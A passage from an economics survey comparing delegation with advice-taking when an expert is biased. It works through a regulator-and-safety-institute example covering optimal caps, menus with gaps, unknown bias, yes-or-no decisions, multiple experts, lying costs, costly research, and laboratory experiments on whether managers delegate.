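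Ordinary vetoes may still be useful for reasons outside Dessein's model. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, modeled project approval and found that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the expert from pursuing low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, studied an expert whose preferences do not depend on the state, such as an institute that wants the strictest possible rule for every product, safe or dangerous. They found that some form of veto is best if the decision-maker is more averse than the expert to the risks of departing from the status quo.

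## Theory: how to limit what the expert may decide

Under full delegation, the institute gets the rule it wants, even when that rule is stricter than any the regulator would ever choose. The regulator might do better by promising how it will respond to each report, for example by setting the rule 0.05 below the danger the institute reports.

Holmström's analysis of delegation starts from the point that, when the decision-maker can't pay for reports, such promises amount to a list of rules the institute may choose from. If the regulator publishes a table that shows which rule follows from each report, the institute finds the rule it likes best and makes whatever report leads to it, true or not. The regulator may as well drop the reports and let the institute pick a rule from the table. With the promise to subtract 0.05, for example, an institute with a bias of 0.1 overstates the danger by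 0.15. The promise's only real effect is that the institute can no longer get any rule above 0.95.

The regulator must therefore decide which options to leave on the menu. Asking for advice also amounts to offering a short menu, so a regulator that can commit to any menu never does worse than with advice. Jain and Roy show that the regulator does strictly better whenever the bias is between 0 and 1/2.

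### The best cap

Suppose again that every danger between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the institute always gets its favourite rule or a stricter one, the regulator's loss is at least b². The regulator can get its loss below b² only by sometimes forcing the institute to choose a rule less strict than its favourite, and the best way to do this is a single cap on strictness.

With a cap of c, the institute chooses its favourite rule when the danger is below c − b, and that rule is too strict by b. For every higher danger it chooses c. The regulator's average loss is

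loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term comes from the dangers for which the institute is free to choose, and the second from those for which the cap binds. As the cap rises, the loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. For biases up to 1/2, this gives

best cap = 1 − b, with a loss of b² − (4/3)b³

When the bias is 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and binds only if the danger is above 0.8. The average danger in those cases is 0.9, so the cap is the rule the regulator would choose if it knew only that the danger was above 0.8. The loss is 0.0087, the same as under a veto whose default is 0.9. Half of the small gain over full delegation comes from forbidding rules above 1.

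The cap matters much more when the bias is 0.3. Full delegation is then worse than deciding with no information, but a cap of 0.7 reduces the loss from 0.09 to 0.054, although the institute gets its favourite rule in only 40% of cases. If the regulator appointed an intermediary instead, the loss would be at best 0.0658.

At a bias of 1/2, the best cap is 0.5. The institute never wants less than that, so it always chooses 0.5. The regulator would have chosen 0.5 without the institute, so an expert this biased doesn't help the decision-maker.

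| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.05 | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Best direct advice | 0.0159 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Full delegation | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 0.0023 | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

A cap reduces the loss from full delegation by a fraction 4b/3, which is 7% when the bias b is 0.05 and 40% when it is 0.3. For a nearly unbiased expert, delegating at all matters more than adding a cap.

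A cap can also replace the vague public studies that Jain and Roy recommend for improving advice. In their main example, headquarters' expected loss (unnormalised) is about 0.0243 with the best study and no cap, and about 0.0067 with the best cap. Under that cap, headquarters has no reason to commission a study. Public information can still help if the bias might be large. For instance, a treasury could tie a spending agency's cap to the official economic forecast and tighten it in a boom, when agencies most want to overspend.

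### When to forbid options in the middle

A menu could also have gaps. Suppose the regulator forbids rules between 0.4 and 0.6 when the bias is 0.1. The institute chooses 0.4 if the danger is between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.6 if it is between 0.4 and 0.5. As with advice, the gap leaves the average error unchanged, but individual errors now vary from 0 to 0.2, which adds 0.0007 to the regulator's loss. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that filling a gap helps however large the expert's bias is, as long as harm grows more than in proportion to the error.

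The argument depends on all dangers being equally likely. If dangers between 0.3 and 0.4 are much more common than those between 0.4 and 0.5, the institute will usually settle for the lower rule, and the regulator may gain from the gap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a condition that rules this out when the bias, b, is constant. As the state (here, the danger) rises, its likelihood must not fall at a proportional rate of 1/b or more. With a bias of 0.1, the likelihood must therefore keep at least 37% of its value whenever the danger rises by 0.1. The condition is easier to meet when the bias is smaller.

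Alonso and Matouschek found the exact condition for quadratic loss when the bias can vary with the state, and showed that a single interval is best if the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. To state the main part of the condition, let x be the expert's favourite decision, F(x) the probability that this favourite is below x, f(x) its density and β(x) the bias at that point. Within the interval where the expert is free to choose,

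F(x) + β(x)f(x) must never decrease as x rises

The condition fails if the bias drops quickly as x rises. Consider an institute that dislikes extremes. It wants a strictness of 1/3 for a harmless product and 2/3 for the most dangerous one, with its favourite rising steadily in between. If the regulator gives it full discretion, the regulator's loss is 0.037. The best menu contains only 0.25 and 0.75, neither of which the institute would ever choose freely. It picks 0.25 if the danger is below 0.5 and 0.75 otherwise, and the regulator's loss falls to 0.021. (Here the regulator does not even need to commit, because it would choose the same two rules after hearing "below 0.5" or "above 0.5".)

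This is a case of a result in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991), which lets the bias change linearly with the state. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) restates the result, saying that a menu of two extreme options is best if the decision-maker's favourite option responds more than twice as strongly to the state as the expert's does and is more extreme at both ends of the range of states.

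Melumad and Shibano also found that an expert who disagrees enough with the decision-maker loses by being consulted. The moderate institute's loss is 0.030 with the two-option menu, but it would be 0.009 if the regulator never consulted the institute and always set the rule at 0.5. Melumad and Shibano suggest this may be why some parties avoid talking before a decision, and why some laws limit the information that decision-makers can extract.

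Amador and colleagues work out another case in which the expert should not be allowed to choose intermediate decisions. In the running example, the regulator believes that most products should be either left alone or banned. It wants a strictness of 0 for any danger below 0.375 and 1 for any danger above 0.625, with a steep rise in between. The institute wants a strictness equal to the danger. The best menu lets the institute choose any strictness up to about 0.07 or from about 0.93 upward, but nothing in between.

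### Beyond quadratic loss

A legislature may mind large errors more or less than quadratic loss implies. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) gives conditions for a wide range of preferences. The simplest apply when the expert is biased upwards and the difference between the two sides' payoffs depends only on the decision, not on the state. A cap is then generally best if higher states are at least as likely as lower ones and the expert's payoff is never more than twice as sharply curved as the decision-maker's. Curvature measures how quickly the harm from each further step grows. If both sides have quadratic loss, their curvatures are equal, which is well within this limit.

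A regulator could also allow rules stricter than the normal limit only if the institute first completes a burdensome, otherwise useless procedure. The burden would discourage the institute from exceeding the limit without good reason. Amador and Bagwell allow for such procedures and find that a plain cap is still best under a version of the same conditions.

Amador and Bagwell apply their theory to the World Trade Organization, whose members mostly negotiate maximum tariffs, not exact ones. The member governments together are the decision-maker, and the expert is a single importing government, which later learns how hard its industries are lobbying for protection. A government under heavy pressure charges the maximum, and others charge less. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted maximum.

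The gap between actual and permitted tariffs does not show that the caps are too loose. In the regulator's example, even the best cap for a bias of 0.1 binds in only 20% of cases. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) applies the same theory to the tariff-negotiating powers that US legislation has delegated since the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934.

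### When the decision-maker does not know the bias

Tanner asks what a decision-maker should do if it knows only how likely each of the expert's possible biases is. It could offer several mandates and let the expert choose one, hoping the choice will reveal the bias. Some US telephone regulation similarly let the regional Bell companies choose between a cap on their prices and various plans for sharing their earnings.

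Offering two simple ranges does not help. The regulator wants to give a more biased institute a lower cap, but that institute is the most eager for the higher one. To make the higher cap less attractive, the regulator has to leave a gap in the range that comes with it.

Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4 and, in this example only, that harm is proportional to the size of the miss. The best single cap is 0.75. Letting the institute choose between two mandates reduces the average miss further, but by less than 1%. The first mandate allows any rule up to 0.75 except those between 0.4 and 0.6. The second allows any rule from 0.4 to 0.735. The more biased institute takes the second because it never wants a rule below 0.4 and would often want the middle options that the first forbids. The less biased institute accepts the gap in the first because it needs the low rules for safe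 products.

With quadratic loss, the variation that gaps cause outweighs the gain from sorting the experts. For losses proportional to a power of the miss, Tanner proved that one cap for everybody is best if the power is 2 or more. If the power is below 2 and every possible bias is below 1/2, some choice of mandates with gaps is better. Tanner also showed that the common cap should be tighter when the pool of possible experts is more biased.

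For quadratic loss, the common cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, as long as the cap leaves every type of expert some choice. With biases of 0.1 and 0.4 equally likely, the cap is 0.71, a little tighter than the 0.75 that the average bias would suggest. The expected loss is 0.047, about 12% more than the 0.042 it would be if the regulator knew which kind of institute it faced.

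### When the expert must deal with others

The institute in the example can simply announce a rule, but many agencies have to make a deal with someone who also has private information. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) study an organisation that buys goods through one of its divisions. The division knows how useful the goods are and is too willing to spend. The supplier knows its own costs. The organisation can't talk to the supplier, but it can restrict the combinations of price and quantity that the division may offer.

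The best restriction is again a kind of cap. The division may offer the supplier any menu it likes, as long as the benefit of the goods is below a certain level. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation only needs to publish a maximum price for each quantity.

Thereze and Vaidya also identify a drawback of delegation in this setting. The supplier can infer some of what the division knows from its offer, so the terms must be acceptable to a supplier who has made that inference. In the procurement case, a cap is still the best the organisation can do under this constraint. In other cases, the constraint makes an efficient outcome impossible. If the delegate and the other party jointly own an asset, no restriction on the delegate's offers can ensure that the asset always goes to whichever of them values it more. A central authority that dealt with both parties could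 achieve this if their shares were similar enough.

An expert may also be free to refuse the task. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) extends the delegation problem to experts whose willingness to take part depends on what they know, which limits how far the decision-maker can restrict them. It also allows the decision-maker to answer a report with a lottery over decisions, which most earlier work excludes.

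### What the designer must know, and the cost of a mistake

A regulator can set a good limit without knowing how dangerous a particular product is, but it does need to know whether the institute wants stricter or more lenient rules than the regulator does. If the institute wants rules 0.1 more lenient, a cap of 0.9 will never bind, and the regulator should instead set a floor of 0.1.

The regulator also needs an estimate of the size of the bias. If it believes the bias is e when it is really b, and sets a cap of 1 − e, the mistake adds

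(e − b)²(e + 2b)/3

to its loss, provided the cap leaves the institute some choice. The table gives the total loss for several caps.

| Cap | Loss if the bias is 0.1 | Loss if the bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0633 |
| 0.8 | 0.0100 | 0.0567 |
| 0.7 | 0.0153 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0460 | 0.0687 |

Underestimating the bias makes the cap less useful, but the regulator still does better than with no cap. The same is true of overestimating it, until the estimate reaches twice the true bias, where the loss equals that of full delegation. A tighter cap does worse than full delegation, but for a bias of 0.1 it still does better than asking for advice unless it is below about 0.57.

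The regulator must also know how common high dangers are, because the right cap equals the average danger when the cap binds. With a bias of 0.1, the cap should be about 0.91 if the likelihood of each danger is proportional to its level, and 0.8 if the likelihood falls steadily to zero at the top of the scale.

A mistake about how high the danger can go causes a much larger loss. Suppose the regulator sets a cap of 0.9, believing that dangers run from 0 to 1, but they are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2. The loss is 0.014, and the regulator would have done better with no cap. If dangers run up to 2, the loss is 0.226, more than twenty times the 0.01 from full delegation. The cap prevents the institute from responding fully to the extreme dangers it sees.

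Two papers look for rules that limit the damage when the decision-maker does not know how likely the different states are. *Random Cap* (2026) finds that drawing the cap at random, and telling the expert the result before the expert chooses, gives a better guarantee than any fixed cap. Any fixed cap works badly for some distribution of states, but no single distribution is as bad for all the caps that might be drawn. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also recommends a random rule. If the decision-maker knows only an upper limit on the bias, it should use the rule that would be right for an expert with that much bias.

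A legislature is more likely to write an emergency clause than to hold a lottery. But if the institute can exceed the cap by declaring an exceptional danger, it will declare one whenever it wants a stricter rule than the cap allows. An emergency clause preserves the cap only if it is triggered by something outside the institute's control, such as an accident that anyone can verify.

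## Theory: when asking for advice does as well or better

Dessein's case for delegation assumes that the decision can take any value on a scale and is made only once, by a decision-maker with no information of its own. It also assumes a single expert who knows the state exactly, without effort or expense, has a known and constant bias, and doesn't mind lying. Dropping these assumptions usually makes advice do better relative to delegation, but not always.

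### Yes-or-no decisions

A regulator often has only two options, such as blocking or allowing the release of a product (or an AI model). Suppose the chance that a product causes a serious accident is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%. The regulator wants to block the product if the chance is above 4%, and the more cautious institute if it is above 2%.

If the institute recommends what it wants, "block" means that the chance is between 2% and 10%, with an average of 6%, and "allow" means that it averages 1%. The regulator therefore follows both recommendations, and the outcome is the same as if the institute had decided. The regulator would rather allow products with a chance between 2% and 4%, but it can't tell them apart from the more dangerous ones. If the decision were on a scale, the regulator would grant slightly less than the institute requested, and the institute would exaggerate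 to compensate, but neither can make such small adjustments when there are only two options.

Now suppose the regulator wants to block only above 6% and the institute above 1%. Advice to block implies an average chance of 5.5%, which is below 6%, so the regulator rightly ignores it and allows every product. Delegating would be worse, because the institute would block 90% of products, and the regulator would rather allow all of those than block them all.

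Garfagnini and colleagues proved a similar result for projects that are either good or bad, where the expert has imperfect evidence about whether a project is good. Asking for advice leads to the same outcome as delegation whenever the advice is informative, and to a better one otherwise. It also requires no commitment, since the regulator follows the recommendation out of self-interest.

The value of advice also depends on what the decision-maker would do without it. In the first example, the regulator would block every product without advice, because the average chance of 5% is above its threshold of 4%. Even a very cautious institute is then useful, because when it says "allow" it goes against its own inclination. In the second example, the regulator would allow every product without advice, and it will follow a "block" recommendation only if the institute's threshold is at least 2%. An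 institute that wants to block above 1% would therefore gain by publicly committing to a threshold of 2%.

### When the decision-maker also knows something

Suppose the right strictness is the danger plus an adjustment for economic conditions. Only the institute knows the danger, only the regulator knows the adjustment, and the institute's bias is 0.1. If the regulator decides after taking advice, it can make the adjustment exactly, so its loss is still 0.0308. If the institute decides, the regulator has to advise the institute about the adjustment and has a reason to understate it.

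If the adjustment varies as widely as the danger, the vagueness of the regulator's reports causes a loss of 0.0308, and the institute's bias adds 0.01. The regulator should therefore keep the decision. It should delegate only if the adjustment's range is less than about 0.72 times the danger's. Garfagnini and colleagues describe a model by Harris and Raviv with this structure, in which each side has a separate piece of the relevant information.

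The two sides may instead have separate evidence about the same question. Garfagnini and colleagues consider a decision-maker with their own evidence about whether a project is good, who could hand the decision to the expert only when that evidence is inconclusive. They found that this does no better than keeping the decision and asking the expert for a simple "accept" or "reject". If the expert can also send a message such as "borderline", advice is strictly better, because the decision-maker can weigh the expert's confidence against their own evidence. Advice also does better than requiring both sides to vote for the project.

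But the decision-maker's own knowledge can make the expert less candid. Garfagnini and colleagues cite a result by Moreno de Barreda that, in the setting of the running example, advice gets worse as the decision-maker's own evidence about the state becomes more precise. In their accept-or-reject model, the decision-maker can gain by promising to ignore some of its own evidence, which gives the expert less reason to slant a recommendation.

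### When the expert knows less

An expert with only rough information may reveal all of it. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016), the expert learns by running independent tests. Suppose a product fails each test with a probability equal to its danger. After k failures in n tests, the best estimate of the danger is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so with three tests the possible estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

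An institute with a bias of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.4 wants a strictness of 0.5. Claiming one more failure would lead to 0.6, which is no closer than 0.4, so the institute is willing to tell the truth. In general, it reports every result truthfully if

b(n + 2) ≤ 1/2

With ten tests, the estimates are only 0.083 apart, so the institute is tempted to exaggerate slightly. It can then credibly say only whether there were more than three failures.

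| What the institute knows (bias 0.1) | Loss from the best advice | Loss from full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Results of 3 tests | 0.0333 | 0.0433 |
| Results of 10 tests | 0.0347 | 0.0239 |
| The exact danger | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |

With seven more tests, the institute gives slightly worse advice but makes much better decisions. Dessein's result therefore depends on the expert having information detailed enough to be worth distorting slightly. A biased body that can only sort products into a few broad classes may still be a good adviser.

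### When the bias is unknown or varies

Suppose the regulator knows that the institute's favourite rule is 0.1 away from its own, but not in which direction, and thinks both directions are equally likely. If the institute asks for 0.6, the danger is either 0.5 or 0.7, so the regulator's best decision is 0.6. Since the regulator doesn't correct the request, the institute has no reason to exaggerate.

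This fails near the ends of the scale. A request for 0.95 could come only from an institute that favours strictness, so the regulator would want to reduce it. In equilibrium, the regulator sets the rule at 0.9 for every institute that wants 0.9 or more, and at 0.1 for every institute that wants 0.1 or less. The loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.01 under full delegation. The best cap would give the same loss if the regulator knew that the institute favoured strictness, but advice requires no commitment. Garfagnini and colleagues credit Marco Ottaviani with showing in 2000 that advice can beat delegation when the bias is uncertain. In this example, the benefit depends on the two directions of bias being equally likely. If the institute probably favours strictness, the regulator will discount its requests again.

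The bias may also change with circumstances. For example, the institute in the previous section disliked extremes, and asking it for advice is better than fully delegating to it. In *Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, Deimen and Szalay (2020) study an owner with shares in a production unit and a sales unit. Contracts align everybody's aims at first, but costs and demand then change. Each unit wants to respond fully to changes in its own costs and not at all to changes in the other's, while the owner wants to take both into account.

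If demand is known and the units split profits fairly equally, the owner does best by consulting both and then deciding. Delegating to the sales unit becomes more attractive as demand grows more uncertain, because that unit sees demand first and everyone wants the same response to it. Delegation therefore suits information that both sides would use the same way. Keeping the decision makes more sense when each unit would consider only its own costs.

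### Several experts

Suppose two institutes know the danger exactly. One wants rules 0.1 stricter than the regulator does, and the other wants them 0.2 stricter. They report at the same time, and the regulator believes whichever report is lower. Neither institute gains by exaggerating, because the regulator would believe the other's truthful report instead, and neither wants to understate the danger. The regulator therefore learns the exact danger and has no loss, whereas delegating to the less biased institute would mean a loss of 0.01.

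Battaglini (1999) showed in a working version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that this result does not hold if the experts make even rare mistakes. Suppose each institute has the same small chance of mistaking the danger for some random level. When the reports differ, the regulator has no reason to trust one over the other, so its best decision is halfway between them. The institute with a bias of 0.1 can then get the rule it wants by exaggerating by 0.2.

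Institutes with opposite biases can also reveal everything in principle, but only if the regulator reacts strangely to disagreement. Suppose one institute wants rules 0.1 stricter than the regulator does and reports 0.52, while the other wants them 0.1 more lenient and reports 0.50. If the regulator responded by choosing anything between 0.32 and 0.70, at least one institute could gain by lying to produce this pair of reports. To keep both honest, the regulator must conclude from a difference of 0.02 that the danger is far from both reports.

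The order of the reports also matters. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, found that a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts one after the other cannot get them to reveal everything they know. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

#### Decisions with several dimensions

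Full revelation is easier when a decision has more than one dimension. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate this with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. The policymaker asks the left-wing analyst only how much the military needs and the right-wing analyst only how much education needs, and gives the rest to healthcare. The left-wing analyst can then move money only between the military and healthcare, and the right-wing analyst only between education and healthcare. Each analyst's aims match the policymaker's on the trade-off that analyst can affect.

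Battaglini (2002) proved that this approach works in almost every case with more than one dimension, however large the experts' biases are, as long as they point in different directions. In an earlier version of the paper, he also found that the outcome survives small mistakes, unlike full revelation on a single scale.

However, Battaglini's result assumes no limits on where the right decision could lie. Real budgets have limits, and Ambrus and Takahashi show that the result can then fail. If the right-wing analyst overstates what education needs, the two reports may add up to more than the whole budget. The policymaker then knows that somebody has lied but not who, and must choose a response that gives neither analyst a reason to lie. When the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no such response exists.

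Ambrus and Takahashi also test whether full revelation is plausible by requiring that small disagreements between the experts change the policymaker's beliefs only slightly. Under this requirement, with two dimensions and a range of possible decisions that has a smooth boundary, experts whose biases differ in direction cannot reveal everything, even if the biases are tiny. Under mild conditions, they can still convey something useful, however large their biases, as long as the biases are not exactly opposed.

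A decision-maker can also use competition when delegating. Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb (2021), in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, study a decision-maker who must give a task to one of two biased and imperfectly informed experts. A second expert can help even if more biased than the first, and the decision-maker prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. This preference is the reverse of the advice for choosing a second adviser.

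#### Keeping one decision and giving up another

Sometimes a decision-maker can improve advice on one matter by delegating another. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, considers two activities whose benefits depend on each other. Suppose a stricter rule makes inspections more valuable, and more inspections make a strict rule more valuable. The regulator sets the rule but lets the institute decide how many inspections to make. The regulator expects the institute to inspect often, so it chooses a stricter rule than it otherwise would. The institute then has less to gain from exaggerating the danger.

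If the two activities are substitutes, sharing control makes advice worse, and one side should control both. In Alonso's model, sharing control is worthwhile only if the conflict is mild and the expert tends to overstate rather than understate.

### Lying costs and repeated advice

Even a modest dislike of lying can change the comparison. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) finds that experts inflate their reports, but the decision-maker can see through much of the inflation. Suppose the institute dislikes overstating the danger by 0.1 as much as it dislikes a rule 0.1 away from its favourite, and both dislikes grow with the square of the distance. The institute then reports a harmless product truthfully and exaggerates more as the danger rises. The exaggeration levels off at 0.1, where the discomfort of a slightly bigger lie equals the gain from a slightly stricter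 rule.

The regulator can infer the true danger from each report unless the danger is above about 0.86, because all products above that level get the highest possible report. The regulator's loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.01 under delegation. The institute suffers the discomfort of exaggerating and gains almost nothing from it. Experiments can measure how strongly real experts dislike lying.

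An adviser can also be truthful because it wants to keep its influence over later decisions. Suppose the regulator handles a long series of products and learns the true danger of each soon after deciding. It trusts the institute's exact figures until it catches an exaggeration, and from then on accepts only "low" or "high". An exaggeration gains the institute at most 0.01 on one decision, but the institute then loses about 0.031 more on every later decision than it did when the regulator trusted it. Unless the institute cares little about the future, it will tell the truth, and the regulator's loss will be zero.

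Repetition helps delegation less than it helps advice, because the institute's bias still causes a loss even if the regulator never overrules the institute. However, the regulator can punish an adviser's exaggeration only if it finds out what the danger was, which may take decades for a rare disaster. Reputation can also distort advice, because an institute afraid of looking alarmist may play down a real danger.

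A decision-maker might also delegate temporarily to learn about the expert. Alonso describes several models in which the decision-maker hands over an early decision, observes what the expert does, and uses what it learns to make later decisions itself.

### When the expert must work to learn

The best-known argument that effort favours delegation comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997). They distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). In their model, the boss may investigate and then overrule the subordinate, who therefore has less reason to find anything out. Deimen and Szalay take the main point to be that delegating formal authority can give the subordinate better incentives to acquire information. Hidir and Migrow find that this can even favour delegating to a less able subordinate. That subordinate works harder than when the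 boss decides, and follows the boss's advice after failing to learn anything.

Argenziano and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a decision-maker who relies entirely on the expert for information. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and one test costs the institute 0.0286, measured in the same units as the loss. If the institute made the decision, it wouldn't run the test, because the result would reduce its loss by only 0.0278. It would set the rule at 0.55, and the regulator's loss would be 0.086.

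Now suppose the institute only advises, and the regulator expects it to run one test. The regulator will set the rule at 1/3 if the institute reports a pass and at 2/3 if it reports a failure. If the institute skips the test, it must still report a pass or a failure, and the better of the two gives it a loss of 0.097. If it runs the test and reports the result truthfully, its loss is 0.087, including the cost of the test. So it runs the test, and the regulator's loss falls to 0.056.

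The adviser works harder than the delegate because it can't choose a safe rule in the middle when it is ignorant. But if the regulator expects no test, the institute won't run one, and the regulator will choose 0.5. Even then, the regulator's loss is 0.083, slightly less than under delegation, because the institute's bias has no effect.

A regulator that can see how much research the institute has done can give it a stronger incentive to do research, because the regulator can ignore advice based on too little. Argenziano and colleagues compare this to US federal courts, which admit expert testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods.

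Their general result is that advice beats delegation when the bias is small relative to the cost of research. With a bias of 0.05, a cost of at least about 0.0019 per test is enough. At that cost, an institute with the power to decide would run eight tests, few enough for an adviser to report the results truthfully. If research costs much less, the institute learns enough to draw fine distinctions, which it can exaggerate, and Dessein's argument for delegation applies again.

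Experts may also choose which questions to study. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019), an expert can learn which decision is best for the expert, which is best for the decision-maker, or both. An expert with the power to decide learns what is best for the expert and does it. An adviser knows that the decision-maker would discount advice based on such research. In the settings the paper identifies, the adviser therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both, and asking for advice works better than delegating.

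#### Limits that encourage research

A decision-maker who delegates can also encourage research by restricting the expert's options. Ball and Gao credit Dezső Szalay with showing in 2005 that forbidding the safe middle option can help, even when the expert is unbiased. An expert who can't choose that option has more reason to find out which of the others is better.

Ball and Gao extend this to biased experts, who choose how hard to work and then learn either the exact state or nothing. Suppose an institute with a bias of 0.1 learns nothing and so wants a rule of 0.6, but the regulator has forbidden everything between 0.5 and 0.7. The institute is indifferent between 0.5 and 0.7. If the regulator raises the top of the gap slightly, the institute will choose 0.5, which is what an uninformed regulator would choose.

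The gap makes the regulator better off by 0.01 when the institute has learned nothing, and worse off by about 0.0007 on average when it has learned the danger. The regulator therefore benefits overall if the institute's research fails more than about 6% of the time, even ignoring the effect on effort. The gap also raises the institute's gain from learning the danger, from 0.083 to 0.093.

In the running example, a gap in the menu is harmful when the expert already knows the state. When the expert must work to learn it, Ball and Gao found that the best menu has a gap for every bias up to 1/4, however hard the research is. The best menu also has a cap, which may be higher than the best cap for an informed expert, because an expert who is free to respond to serious dangers has more reason to learn about them.

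### Choosing a biased expert on purpose

The same reasoning implies that a slightly biased expert can be better than an unbiased one. An unbiased institute with no information wants 0.5, like the regulator, so forbidding that rule hurts both. With a biased institute, the regulator can forbid the rule the institute prefers and still allow the one the regulator prefers. In Ball and Gao's main example, the best bias is at most about 0.045. The gain over an unbiased expert is small, about what the regulator would lose by delegating to a fully informed expert with a bias of 0.027, which is only about 0.0007 in the running example.

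Differences of opinion can also be useful, because they can give an expert more reason to learn the truth. *Optimally Biased Expertise* considers an expert who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but has different initial beliefs about which policy will achieve it. Suppose a president is 80% sure that the first of two policies is right. An expert who agrees would give up at most 20% of the value of a correct decision to learn the truth, because they already expect the first policy to be right 80% of the time. An expert who thinks the two policies are equally likely to be right would give up as much as 50%.

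If experts can also choose what kind of evidence to gather, one whose beliefs are very different from the president's will look for different evidence and sometimes make decisions the president dislikes. The best choice is therefore an expert who leans the same way as the president but less strongly. This holds whether the expert makes the decision or only recommends one, so the president can benefit from appointing a less certain expert without giving up the right to decide.

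## Laboratory experiments: do people delegate when they should?

Experts may give more honest advice than the theory assumes, which would weaken the case for delegating. Decision-makers may also keep decisions they would do better to delegate. Experiments can tell these two possibilities apart.

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) used two games in which an uninformed decision-maker either delegated fully to an informed expert or kept the decision and received a message from the expert. In the first game, both sides would earn less under delegation than if the expert gave honest advice or the decision-maker ignored the expert. Decision-makers almost always kept the decision, and the experts told them the truth. In the second game, the expert's message conveyed no information in the only equilibrium under advice, and both sides would earn more under delegation.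 Decision-makers delegated more often than they kept the decision, but when they kept it, some experts still gave them useful information.

Lai and Lim explain this reluctance with a level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In a typical version, the simplest experts tell the truth and the simplest decision-makers believe them. Experts one level up lie to exploit the believers, decision-makers above them discount the lies, and so on. A decision-maker who expects the expert to be less than fully strategic has a reason to ask for advice rather than delegate. The experts behaved consistently with that belief, so keeping the decision was not simply a mistake.

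### Three projects and a possible conflict

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also let managers limit what a delegate could choose. Their 466 subjects in Amsterdam played as managers and workers. Each pair had to carry out one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four states had occurred. The table lists the points each project earned, with the manager's points first.

| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
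|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

In the first three states, the manager and the worker wanted the same project. In state 4, the manager wanted A, the worker wanted C, and B was a compromise. The first three states were equally likely, and their combined probability was 0.75, 0.6 or 0.4.

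A worker with a free choice takes C in state 4, which leaves the manager with 10 points. If the manager forbids C, the worker takes B in state 4 and the manager gets 80 points, but the manager's payoff in state 3 falls from 100 to 10. When interests agree with probability 0.75, conflict is rare enough that the manager should allow all three projects, for an average of 72.5 points. When the probability is 0.6, the manager should forbid C and expect 70 points. When it is 0.4, the manager should permit only A, which amounts to deciding alone, and expect 82.7 points.

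#### How advice can beat the best mandate

If neither side randomises, advice never beats the best mandate in this game, much as Dessein's argument suggests. At 0.6, for example, the worker can credibly reveal only whether the state is 1. The manager then chooses A in state 1 and B otherwise, and earns the same 70 points.

But there is a second equilibrium at 0.6, in which both sides sometimes randomise. The worker tells the truth in the first three states, but in state 4 claims state 2 about 55% of the time and state 3 about 45% of the time. The manager chooses B after hearing "state 2", and after hearing "state 3" chooses C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11.

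Neither the worker nor the manager can gain by changing strategy. In state 4, claiming state 2 gives the worker 80 points for sure. Claiming state 3 gives the worker either 120 or 10, which also comes to 80 on average. The manager knows that about 48% of "state 3" claims are false, and at that rate A and C give the manager the same expected points.

This equilibrium gives the manager 75.3 points on average, 5.3 more than the best mandate. The worker settles for the compromise about half the time because of the risk of getting A, yet the manager still usually chooses C when C is best for both. A list of permitted projects can't achieve this, because a delegate who knows the state always takes a favourite from the list. Such equilibria don't arise in Dessein's analysis because his decision-maker has a single best response to any belief about the state, and so never randomises. When interests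 agree with probability 0.75, randomising gains the manager only 1.6 points over the best mandate, and at 0.4 this equilibrium does not exist.

#### What the managers and workers did

Subjects first played 20 rounds in which they had to use advice and 20 in which they had to use delegation. In the delegation rounds, managers allowed fewer projects when conflict was more likely. Over the last ten of these rounds, they allowed an average of 2.6 projects when interests agreed with probability 0.75, 1.9 at 0.6 and 1.7 at 0.4.

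When managers could then choose between the two arrangements, they delegated in only 37%, 35% and 29% of cases respectively. The decline is not statistically significant. At 0.4, nearly half of the mandates allowed only one project, so the worker had no choice. Some managers later chose between advice and delegation without limits, and delegated in just 15% of cases at 0.6 and 6% at 0.4.

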